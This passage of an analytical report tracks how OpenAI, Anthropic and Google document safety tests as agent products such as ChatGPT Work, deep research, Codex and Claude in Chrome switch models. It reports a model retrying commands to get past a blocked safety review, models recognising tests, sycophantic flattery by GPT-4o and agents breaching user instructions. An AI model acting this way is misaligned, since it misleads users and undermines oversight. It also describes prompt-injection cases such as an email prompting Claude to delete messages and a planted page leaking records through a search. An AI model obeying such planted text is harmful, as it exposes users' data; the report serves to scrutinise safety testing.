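OpenAI then trained the agent's model to resist the new attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI concedes that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But the announcement doesn't name the new model, give the date of the change, report any test scores, or refer to a system card or addendum.

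Scores would have been useful for more than prompt injection, because training a model to distrust instructions on web pages could also make it refuse legitimate tasks or change when it asks for confirmation. OpenAI also didn't say whether the agent in ordinary ChatGPT, which might have needed the new model just as much, received it.

In a version of Atlas dated February 24, 2026, OpenAI also made the agent more persistent on repetitive tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails, according to the release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI doesn't explain there whether the change came from a new model or new instructions. Either way, an agent that reads more emails in one task has more chances to encounter a malicious one.

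Atlas lasted less than ten months. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that the browser would stop working on August 9.

### The replacement by ChatGPT Work

OpenAI announced the end of Atlas on the day it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks across apps, files and websites. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), Work used technology from Codex and ran on a new model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the model came in a powerful version called Sol, a fast one called Luna, and a compromise between them called Terra. OpenAI's launch post doesn't specify which version Work used.

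OpenAI ended ChatGPT agent much less visibly than Atlas. Atlas users had a month's notice and instructions for moving their data, and OpenAI gave similar notice for several minor features that summer. However, its main release notes have no entry for the end of ChatGPT agent. On June 4, 2026, they still listed agent mode among the features that a new security setting would restrict. By September, the help page described the agent as "no longer available" and directed readers to Work, so OpenAI withdrew it between June 4 and September.

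OpenAI had changed little else on that page. Below the notice, the page still explained how to start the agent and described it as "currently available" on five paid plans, with limits of 40 or 400 messages a month. It also referred readers to the July 2025 system card for more on protection against prompt injection. The launch post was clearer, because OpenAI had added a line at the top marking it outdated.

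The July card is a poor guide to the new product, Work. ChatGPT agent worked on a virtual computer, but the desktop version of Work can also use files and operate apps on the user's own computer. Work can run scheduled tasks while the user is away. On the web, business administrators can configure its network access, so the card's terminal limits may not apply.

The clearest break with the card came on August 25, 2026, when OpenAI let Work carry out tasks on some websites that require a login. Under watch mode, ChatGPT agent had paused on sensitive sites when the user left. OpenAI now told users they could hand over a task and "step away while it keeps working". Work still asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as payments, and the model can't see the user's password. The announcement doesn't mention watch mode, which would stop Work when the user stepped away from any site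 where it applied.

Work also has a safeguard called Auto-review, which ChatGPT agent's card doesn't describe. It uses OpenAI's "most advanced models" to check important actions involving connected apps before the agent takes them. The launch post doesn't give a detection rate for Auto-review. If OpenAI replaces the reviewing model whenever a more advanced one appears, any published rate could soon become outdated.

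It is unclear which safety document covers Work, because OpenAI doesn't name one in the launch post or the main release notes. The GPT-5.6 system card is the obvious place to look for tests of the original model, but OpenAI doesn't direct users to it in its announcements of Work. A model's card also wouldn't necessarily cover Auto-review or the website logins, which OpenAI added almost seven weeks after launch.

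OpenAI has kept a much better record of Work's models than it did for ChatGPT agent. Its release notes list the arrival of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. When OpenAI changed the models in ordinary chat on October 7, it said that Work's models would stay the same. It also warns in the notes that some Plus and Pro users may see Terra instead of Sol in one of Work's default settings.

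Users can usually tell from this information which model they are running, but they still have to work out which safety tests apply to it. OpenAI could state which tests apply in the same entries. When it released o3-pro in June 2025, it explained in the release notes that o3-pro had the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to o3's system card for safety details.

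## Deep research: from o3 to "the latest models"

Users of deep research, OpenAI's web research tool, can't look up which model they are running, though users of ChatGPT Work usually can. OpenAI named the model when it launched deep research in February 2025 and published a system card for the product three weeks later. By June 2026, OpenAI said on its help page only that deep research used "the latest models".

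### The sequence of models

OpenAI launched deep research ten weeks before it released o3. The product initially ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for browsing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), a report took 5 to 30 minutes, and Pro subscribers could request 100 a month.

In April, OpenAI added a cheaper version built on the smaller o4-mini, which let it raise the monthly limit to 250 reports for Pro subscribers and 25 for Plus, and give free users five. Once a user reached the limit for the full version, ChatGPT automatically switched to the cheaper one. The model behind a report could therefore depend on how many reports the user had already requested that month.

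The next model change was harder to trace. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported that the tool had moved from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2, a change OpenAI had announced on X. In its release notes for February 10, 2026, OpenAI described connected apps, searches limited to chosen websites and a redesigned sidebar, but didn't name a model. The update it added to the launch post that day didn't name one either.

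OpenAI kept the old version for about six more weeks. On March 19, it announced that it would remove the "legacy deep research mode" on March 26. The legacy mode was presumably the o3 version, although the notice doesn't identify its model.

| Date | Change | Model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Launch | Early version of o3, trained for browsing |
| April 24, 2025 | Lighter version added | Version of o4-mini |
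| June 26, 2025 (snapshot date) | Separate models for developers | o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research |
| February 10, 2026 | ChatGPT version updated | GPT-5.2, named on X |
| March 26, 2026 | Removal date for the legacy mode | Not named |
| July 23, 2026 | Developer models shut down | GPT-5.6 Sol recommended instead |

Deep research may not have used GPT-5.2 for long either. On March 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT and advertised improvements in "deep web research", but did not specify whether the deep research tool used it. In December 2026, the main text of the tool's launch post still described its model as a version of o3.

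### What the 2025 card tested

The day after the launch, OpenAI disclosed that it had rated the model "Medium" risk. It also promised to publish a system card when it extended access to Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out on February 25, the day those subscribers got access.

Several of its tests addressed the risks of a tool that reads many web pages. One was privacy, because scattered facts about a person's address, interests and family can reveal much more when combined. To reduce this risk, OpenAI added safety training and a blocklist. It then tested compliance with its personal data policy, and deep research scored 96% on 55 handwritten prompts and 98% on 200 synthetic ones. A "rails free" version, apparently without the new protections, scored 69% and 78%. Of the two protections, only the blocklist could carry over unchanged to a new model.

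OpenAI tried five kinds of prompt injection attack, in text alone and in material with images. Each aimed to change the final answer, for example by making the model recommend a particular website. The published percentages are as follows.

| Material | Successful attacks before mitigations | Successful attacks after mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30 of 986 (3%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) |
| With images | 18 of 161 (11%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

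None of these attacks tried to steal data, although OpenAI listed data theft as one of the two main dangers. To prevent it, OpenAI blocked the tool from constructing web addresses or visiting arbitrary ones. Otherwise, an attacker could have made the model put a user's secret key into the address of a page the attacker controlled. OpenAI didn't report a separate test of this restriction.

Deep research could also run Python code, but only in an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI used the same environment for GPT-4o and gave no new test result for it. Both protections could still apply after a model change if OpenAI kept them.

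The results on accuracy were mixed. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, deep research answered 86% correctly and made up facts in 13% of cases, compared with 50% and 30% for GPT-4o. OpenAI thought the 13% figure overstated the true rate, because some of the test's answers were out of date. But on a bias test, when a question didn't contain enough information to answer, deep research correctly chose "unknown" only 63% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4o. This is worrying because deep research writes reports from incomplete evidence.

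OpenAI rated the model "Medium" in all four categories of severe risk, the highest rating at which its policy then allowed a release.

| Category | Main evidence for the "Medium" rating |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Solved 47% of professional-level hacking exercises without browsing and 70% with it |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat |
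| Persuasion | Wrote arguments that ranked around the 80th to 90th percentile of human ones |
| Model autonomy | Resolved 68% of the software problems in a standard coding test |

A model that can browse may find published solutions to the cybersecurity exercises used to test it. This happened in many of deep research's attempts, so its score partly measured its ability to look up answers. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate per attempt on professional exercises fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and there was no clear difference between the model with and without browsing.

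OpenAI warned, as it later did in the o3 card, that its models were close to the "High" threshold in biology. Before the final safety training, the model scored above 20% on every stage of a question set about creating a biological threat. The released model refused to answer and scored zero on the physical steps, and OpenAI would need to train any replacement to refuse in the same way.

In the card, OpenAI considered deep research poorly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive and limited to a small number of requests. Within two months, the o4-mini version weakened this argument by lowering the cost and raising the limits. Even 250 reports a month is too few for a mass campaign, so the conclusion probably still held, but OpenAI didn't revisit it when announcing the change.

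### What later cards repeated

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, doesn't mention deep research. The card appeared on December 11, two months before deep research adopted the model, which explains the original omission. OpenAI revised the card on April 24, 2026, to add tests of whether a monitor can understand the model's behaviour from its written reasoning. The revision added nothing about deep research, which had used GPT-5.2 for at least some of the previous ten weeks.

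The card does cover some of the same risks. It has prompt injection tests for simulated email connections and for function calls, which are the requests a model makes to other software. These tests are relevant to connected apps, and GPT-5.2 did very well on them. However, OpenAI took the test cases from the data it used for training, and cautioned that they don't measure how well the model resists new attacks. The tests also don't reproduce a long research task in which the model might read hundreds of web pages.

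OpenAI tested factual accuracy with prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in five subject areas when it could browse. Research reports are much longer than most ChatGPT answers, and The Decoder noted that the risk of mistakes increases with length. If the 1% is a rate per claim, a report with 200 claims could contain one or two errors.

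Privacy has the least coverage. The general content tests may include some requests for personal data, but OpenAI doesn't describe a test of whether GPT-5.2 would compile a profile of someone from many websites.

The original deep research model was rated "Medium" in biology and chemistry, but OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as "High" and applied the corresponding safeguards. Anyone relying on the 2025 card would have had the wrong biological rating for the new model.

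OpenAI repeated one of the 2025 tests, PersonQA, in the July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent. The agent answered 94.3% of the questions correctly, and o3 with browsing answered 96.6%. The original deep research model, an early version of o3, had scored only 86%. The difference could come from the newer models or from corrections to the test. Either way, ChatGPT agent was a different product, and OpenAI kept the original deep research available alongside it.

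The December card for GPT-5.2 covers two versions, Instant and Thinking, and The Decoder doesn't specify which one deep research used. OpenAI had given the o3 model in the original deep research extra training for research. If it did the same with GPT-5.2, the card describes only the model before that training.

### Which models are "the latest"?

As of November 27, 2026, OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* attributed the tool to "the latest models" and offered users an unnamed "legacy model". Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI used the singular, "the latest model". A copy of the page from June has the same wording, so users can't tell from the page whether the model changed in between.

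Deep research could have used any of several models OpenAI had released that autumn. In ordinary chat, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users had GPT-6 Sol, Free and Go users had GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. Work had GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Deep research could also have used a different model for each subscription plan, or a specially trained version. Readers need the model's name to find the right safety tests, but "the latest models" doesn't identify one, and the phrase stays accurate when OpenAI replaces the models.

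The help page also shows a change in how the tool handles private data. In June, OpenAI told users to choose which sources deep research could use, including connected apps. By November, eligible apps were "available automatically" if their permissions allowed it. Another part of the November page still lists only the public web and uploaded files as default sources, so the exact behaviour is unclear.

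Connected apps expose deep research to the kind of data theft that threatened ChatGPT agent. In an example from OpenAI's guide for developers, an attacker could hide instructions on a web page for the model to include a customer's record in its next search, which would send the record to the attacker. OpenAI advises developers to research the public web first and then use private data in a separate step without web access. The help page doesn't explain whether ChatGPT separates the steps this way. Deep research has read-only access to connected apps, according to the help page, but in OpenAI's example a search is enough to leak the data.

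According to the developer guide, ChatGPT used a second model, such as GPT-4.1, to clarify a user's request and rewrite it before the research began. The first GPT-4.1 snapshot dates from April 14, 2025, so the February card couldn't have covered it.

Some older documentation had also become unreliable. In August 2026, the guide still recommended the two developer models that OpenAI had shut down in July. By November, OpenAI's list of model retirements showed only upcoming shutdowns, so it no longer included these two models.

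The web version of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) replaces the original PDF's table of product safeguards with a table of risk thresholds from a policy that OpenAI adopted two months after the card. This looks like a publishing error. The missing table lists protections, including filters on the model's output, that a reader might want to check after a model swap.

### Is a card for each model enough?

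OpenAI could reasonably argue that deep research no longer needs its own card, because each new model has one. As with o3 Operator, repeating all the severe-risk tests for another product built on the same model would probably add little. The original tool needed separate tests because it ran on a specially trained version of o3 that OpenAI hadn't yet released. If deep research now runs on a general-purpose model, that model's card is a much better guide to it than the o3 card would have been in 2025.

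But this argument only works if users know which model they have. OpenAI could tell them by adding one dated line to the help page that names the model and links to its card.

It would still leave a gap in testing. In 2025, OpenAI thought the risks of compiling personal information and reading malicious web pages were serious enough to create new tests for them. GPT-5.2's card doesn't report results from either set. The tool could originally read only the open web and uploaded files, so the original card didn't cover the route to private data that connected apps have since added. OpenAI could rerun the 255 privacy prompts and roughly 1,200 prompt injection cases at each model swap, and add cases in which a web page tries to steal data from an app. This would take far less work than a new system card.

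### Google's Deep Research

Google has also changed the model behind its own Deep Research tool without renaming the tool. It launched Deep Research in December 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, moved it to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in March 2025, and offered it with Gemini 2.5 Pro in April. In December 2025, it released a version for developers based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google named the model each time, so users could at least look for that model's card.

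It is less clear whether Google has published a safety document for Deep Research itself. The AI Agent Index counted only one Google card, for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but it covered too few products to rule out a separate Deep Research document.

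## ChatGPT and Codex: model updates and dated addenda

OpenAI names the models in ordinary ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, so users of these products have more information than users of deep research. But one name can cover several versions, because OpenAI often updates a model without renaming it. It announced updates to GPT-4o in short release notes without safety results. By the autumn of 2026, it was publishing dated safety documents for many updates, some on the day of release.

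### GPT-4o and the flattering update

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025. Some changed the model considerably. The January 2025 update, for example, extended the model's training data by seven months, to June 2024. The entry for August 12, 2024, was much less informative. It began with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and OpenAI acknowledged that it was still working out how to measure and describe changes in a model's behaviour.

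On April 25, 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o was now better at saving memories and solving science and maths problems, and mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. This can cause harm, for instance when a user describes a delusion or a dangerous plan and the model encourages it. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had withdrawn the update.

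In a follow-up post in May, OpenAI promised to treat problems like sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch and to let some users try updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

None of the six entries refers to a safety document. By late April 2025, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o six times since the model's August 2024 system card.

OpenAI didn't always keep its promise to announce updates. On June 6, 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini released less than a week earlier, because its monitoring had quickly detected more flagged content. The release notes have no entry for that version's release, so their readers learned of it only when OpenAI withdrew it.

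On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers in two settings, and accidentally reduced it in a third, called Extended. The entry describing these changes is dated 25 days later, February 4, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting.

### From a results page to dated documents

In May 2025, OpenAI opened a safety evaluations hub, a web page where it could report test results after a model's launch. When it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on May 14, it referred readers to the hub for detailed safety results. Developers had been using GPT-4.1 since April, and OpenAI had shared its earlier results only in the launch post.

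A page of current scores suits models that change under one name, as long as each score has a date and a version. It is unclear how long OpenAI maintained the hub, which the release notes mention only in the GPT-4.1 entry. By mid-2026, according to ConductAtlas's archived copy of OpenAI's safety page, the company was directing readers to a newer "deployment safety hub". The newer hub contains system cards, addenda and documents for individual updates, each with its own page and publication date. Some of the longer cards also have a change log.

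An early document for an update that kept the model's name concerned mental health. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, but it now considered GPT-5 Instant just as good at handling them and began sending some to that model instead.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) followed on October 27. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The addendum compares two dated versions of the same model, the new one and that of August 15. Aigazine, a news site, reported that the mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. Another score, apparently for discouraging emotional reliance on the model, rose from 0.507 to 0.976.

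These are large gains, but they also show how poorly the August version had done. OpenAI published the August version's result more than three weeks after it began replacing that model, too late to help anyone deciding in September whether to rely on it.

OpenAI didn't routinely publish such documents at first. In the first half of 2026, it gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality through new instructions, then updated the model itself. It later updated GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. The release notes for these changes describe improvements such as a more measured tone or fewer teaser phrases, and don't mention safety results.

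When an update changes a model's tone, a few scores for sycophancy and mental health would be a reasonable minimum, since OpenAI had also described the flattering GPT-4o update partly as a subtle change in style. A full system card for every such update would be excessive.

The release notes also have no entry for a June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, although OpenAI used the "June Update" as a baseline in its next safety document. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers records that on June 24 OpenAI replaced the model behind "chat-latest", a name developers can use to get whichever model ChatGPT currently uses for chat. This is probably the same update.

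### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published a preview card for GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, followed on July 9 by the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covered all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. On August 6, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary chat. They replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which NDTV reported had replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default that spring.

The July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so a Plus subscriber could use one version of GPT-5.6 Sol in a chat and another in Codex. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company optimised the new version for everyday conversations.

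OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card published with the update, clearly distinguishes the models that share the name. It labels them "July" and "August", specifies in the first paragraph which products use which, and explains which tests OpenAI didn't repeat.

| Treatment in the August card | Tests and safeguards |
|---|---|
| Tested again | Disallowed content, images, mental health conversations, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health questions, factual accuracy, most biology tests |
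| Tested on near-final versions | Cybersecurity |
| Tested for the first time in a card | Behaviour with users under 18 |
| Inherited from July | Rating for AI self-improvement, safeguards against severe misuse |
| Not run | One advanced biology test |

OpenAI's reasons for the gaps are mostly convincing. It did no further training aimed at cybersecurity between the near-final versions and the released ones. It left out the biology test because the models had scored below the thresholds on the two related tests, so a third result couldn't have changed the rating. It reused the July Sol's self-improvement rating for the August Sol because the two performed similarly on several intelligence tests. This last reason is the weakest, since OpenAI doesn't name those tests or give their results. Still, a model tuned for shorter chat answers is unlikely to have become much better at AI research.

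Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three difficult sets of prompts, and its score on a test of questions from clinicians rose from 38.4 to 54.0. Sol and Luna both matched earlier Instant models on prompt injection. On disallowed content, both were comparable to the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant except for gore and, in Sol's case, sexual content. OpenAI used an additional safeguard to keep graphic sexual content from reaching users.

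The most serious problem was that Sol did significantly worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm tests. In these tests, a simulated user pressures the model over a long conversation, and OpenAI measures the share of responses that comply with its policies. OpenAI released Sol anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It promised to monitor the model and investigate the discrepancy.

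OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the simulated test, so the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are a small share of ChatGPT's traffic, so a short trial could easily miss an increase in bad responses to them. OpenAI doesn't give the size or length of its trial, which makes the result hard to weigh against the regression. OpenAI did at least disclose the regression on the day of release.

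The August card is less useful for comparing the two models called Sol because most of its safety comparisons use GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that Sol replaced in chat. It does compare the two Sols on avoiding unsafe answers about biology. On the most severe prompts, the July Sol scored 0.943 and the August Sol 0.954. On prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, they scored 0.911 and 0.945. The card doesn't show whether the July Sol, which is still used in Codex, also had the self-harm problem.

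OpenAI warns that the scores its cards give for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. Different scores for GPT-5.5 Instant in two cards may therefore come from different versions of the model. OpenAI also changes its policies, test questions and grading over time, and it advises against comparing new results with old scores that it hasn't reprinted.

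Using the latest version is sensible for deciding whether to replace the current model, but it makes one model harder to follow over time. OpenAI could largely solve this by dating every column. It dates the "GPT-5.5-Instant June Update" column in its comparison of disallowed content, but the health results table in the same card labels a column only "GPT-5.5 Instant".

### Codex's cards and addenda

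OpenAI has changed the model in Codex many times since 2025, and the safety documents accompanying these changes have varied. The table covers the main models whose documents can be traced, plus three for which the release notes don't point to any document.

| Model | Released | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | May 2025 | Addendum to the o3 and o4-mini card |
| GPT-5-Codex | September 15, 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card |
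| GPT-5-Codex-Mini | Autumn 2025 | None named |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | None named |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | Full card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5.2 card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | Full card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, July versions | July 9, 2026 | Full card for GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Full card |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22, 2026 | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
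| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29, 2026 | None named |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26, 2026 | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |

OpenAI hasn't explained how it chooses between an addendum and a full card, but it generally seems to have written an addendum when a Codex model was a variant of one that already had a card. For example, codex-1 was a version of o3, and GPT-5-Codex was a version of GPT-5. GPT-5.3-Codex came out a month before GPT-5.3 Instant, so there was no GPT-5.3 card to supplement. GPT-5.1 had only an addendum of its own, which may be why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max received a full card.

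The two models from late 2025 with no named document are harder to account for. GPT-5.1-Codex has no launch entry in the release notes, which mention it only in a comparison with its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The heading of the successor's entry misnames it "GPT-5-Codex-Max", although the text has the correct name. With names this similar, the error could send a reader to the wrong card.

GPT-5-Codex-Mini was a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5-Codex. Codex offered to switch users to it when they reached 90% of their five-hour usage limit. Users who accepted partway through a project moved from a model with an addendum to one whose OpenAI announcement mentions no safety document.

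OpenAI brought GPT-5.3-Codex's coding abilities into a general model, GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models in Codex don't have separate Codex names either. This makes their system cards easier to find, but the cards have to cover chat, coding and other agent work, so readers must check which tests used Codex's tools and safeguards.

Users may also be on different models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, the Codex desktop app kept any model that users had selected manually, according to OpenAI. A card for the newest model therefore didn't necessarily apply to those users.

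### The GPT-6 documents

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. The card's change log records clarifications on September 9 and corrected health scores on September 22, after OpenAI found an error in its test setup. OpenAI added an appendix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same day. These dated updates are a clear improvement on the Operator card, which had no notice of the change to o3.

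The appendix also reports the kind of test needed when an agent product's model changes. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Sol would handle 50,319 tasks from its employees' use of Codex and compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model received 42 flags for more serious misbehaviour, 36% fewer than the old model's 66.

GPT-6 Sol showed signs of recognising that it was in a test in 4.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for its predecessor. Recognising a test could have made it look better behaved, but the reduction was about the same when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either of these models or GPT-6 Astra showed such signs. A bigger limitation is that, as OpenAI acknowledges, its employees may use Codex differently from its customers.

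OpenAI also tested how the models responded when Auto-review blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 7.3% of attempts, usually by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Sol never did.

Three days after publishing the appendix, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and Luna worse at understanding images in Codex and in the developer version. The fix made the models better at operating a computer, and OpenAI advised developers whose work involved images to rerun their own tests. The card's change log doesn't mention the fix. Most of the appendix's results probably don't depend on images, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it reran the tests that do.

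On September 29, OpenAI added another appendix, which covers dots, a new ChatGPT product. A dot is an always-on agent that has its own cloud computer and can keep working between conversations. OpenAI had already tested the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, so it focused on risks from the way dots work. In one test, it sent dots 16,600 malicious emails mixed with harmless ones and recorded no successful attacks.

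Another test gave dots a series of related tasks during which their permissions changed. OpenAI flagged moderate breaches of the user's instructions in 8.6% of cases when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. A single-task test of the model would not have shown this increase.

In some tests, OpenAI ran the same model in both the Codex and dots setups. The overall rate of severe misbehaviour was slightly lower with dots, at 0.84%. Comparisons like this separate the product's effect on a result from the model's.

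GPT-6.1 Sol became available in Codex and ChatGPT Work on the same day as dots, but with much less visible documentation. Neither the release notes nor the developer changelog mentions a safety document for the model, and the Astra card's change log has no entry for it. A separate safety document may exist, but users can't find it through the announcements.

In October, OpenAI again gave ordinary chat different versions of models already available in Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, the day the rollout began, covers the new versions. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news article about the document, reports that OpenAI compared the new versions with the September ones on resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks. The October versions scored slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Readers of the August card could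 not make this comparison between the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same article reported worse results on self-harm, gore and sexual content than for GPT-5.6. The clearest decline was in a test of whether the model discourages emotional reliance in users under 18. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI was about to give to free users, scored 0.734, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The addendum on sensitive conversations had covered the same subject a year earlier.

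OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26, the day it released GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum has sections on agent tasks, prompt injection and Auto-review, so it covers Codex more directly than a document about chat would.

The deployment safety site also lists an addendum for an October 29 update to GPT-6 Luna. Neither ChatGPT's release notes nor the developer changelog has an entry for that update, so users who follow only the release notes wouldn't know to look for the addendum. This is the reverse of GPT-4o, for which users had release notes but no safety documents.

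OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17 and covers new versions of Astra and Sol. If OpenAI moves dots from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra without repeating the September email and permission tests, the results of those tests will be inherited from the older model.

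## Claude Code and Claude in Chrome: product tests inside model cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and reports tests of its agent products in the same document. Its coding agent, Claude Code, and its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, have no lasting cards of their own, whereas Operator had one. Users get new results with each model release, but Anthropic also changes the products between releases, and not every user moves to the newest model.

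### Product tests in the newest cards

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, has a chapter on agents. The chapter covers malicious use of Claude Code, harmful computer-use tasks, and prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use.

For the Claude Code test, Anthropic used the product's standard tools and system prompt but left out the extra safeguards that may run in the released product. The test has 61 requests that the model should refuse, such as writing malware, and 61 that it should help with, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times. A separate test gives an agent operating a computer 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data without permission.

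| Model | Malicious Claude Code requests refused | Permitted Claude Code requests completed | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Fable 5.1 refuses more malicious coding requests than Opus 5 but fewer harmful computer-use tasks. The computer-use difference is about nine tasks out of 112. Part of it may come from the test settings, because Anthropic averaged Opus 5's results with and without extended thinking (written reasoning before an answer) but tested the Mythos models only with it.

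The Claude Code scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because Anthropic has since updated the test, so readers should compare models within one card. Opus 4.8 doesn't appear in either set of results, although it answers some of the requests that Fable 5.1's safeguards block.

Anthropic did include this fallback in the prompt injection tests, to match what users experience. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in the card's tests worked on the fallback model. If so, the successful attacks are better evidence about Opus 4.8 than about Fable 5.1, and Anthropic could change the score by choosing a different fallback.

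According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because cybersecurity safeguards also interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic announced the newest model, a further update, on November 9, 2026, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), goes through the model's card chapter by chapter. The card's sections on agentic safety and prompt injection are numbered as in the September card, so readers can find the corresponding tests.

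### Claude in Chrome's changing tests

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that can read pages, click links and fill in forms on sites where the user is already logged in. Anthropic began testing it in August 2025, under the name Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported that new safeguards reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one attack that worked before the safeguards were added, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as hidden form fields, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

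Anthropic ran these tests in "autonomous mode", in which Claude acted with fewer confirmations. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", though he noted that Anthropic didn't recommend that mode.

The table below shows the main results since then. The last three rows come from an undated Anthropic announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. It probably dates from July or August 2026, since it covers Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 but not Fable 5.1.

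| Date | Attacks | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with November 2025 safeguards |
| Mid-2026 | Same | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
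| Mid-2026 | Same | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

The November 2025 test was the most useful for understanding a model change. Anthropic tested four models alone, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved safeguards. With the original safeguards, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Sonnet 4 and 7.6% against Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards reduced the rate for Sonnet 4 to 2.0%. In this test, better safeguards helped much more than a better model, so a user who stayed on Sonnet 4 still got most of the benefit.

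The results for Opus 4.5 also show how quickly a low attack success rate can go out of date. In November 2025, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against the model with Anthropic's improved safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic tested the same model, with the strongest safeguards from that November, against new and stronger attacks, and 16.7% of them succeeded.

Anthropic replaced an evaluation first developed for the Chrome pilot because it had become too easy for newer models. None of its attacks succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the additional safeguards. The company ran the old evaluation's final tests in Cowork, its agent for office tasks.

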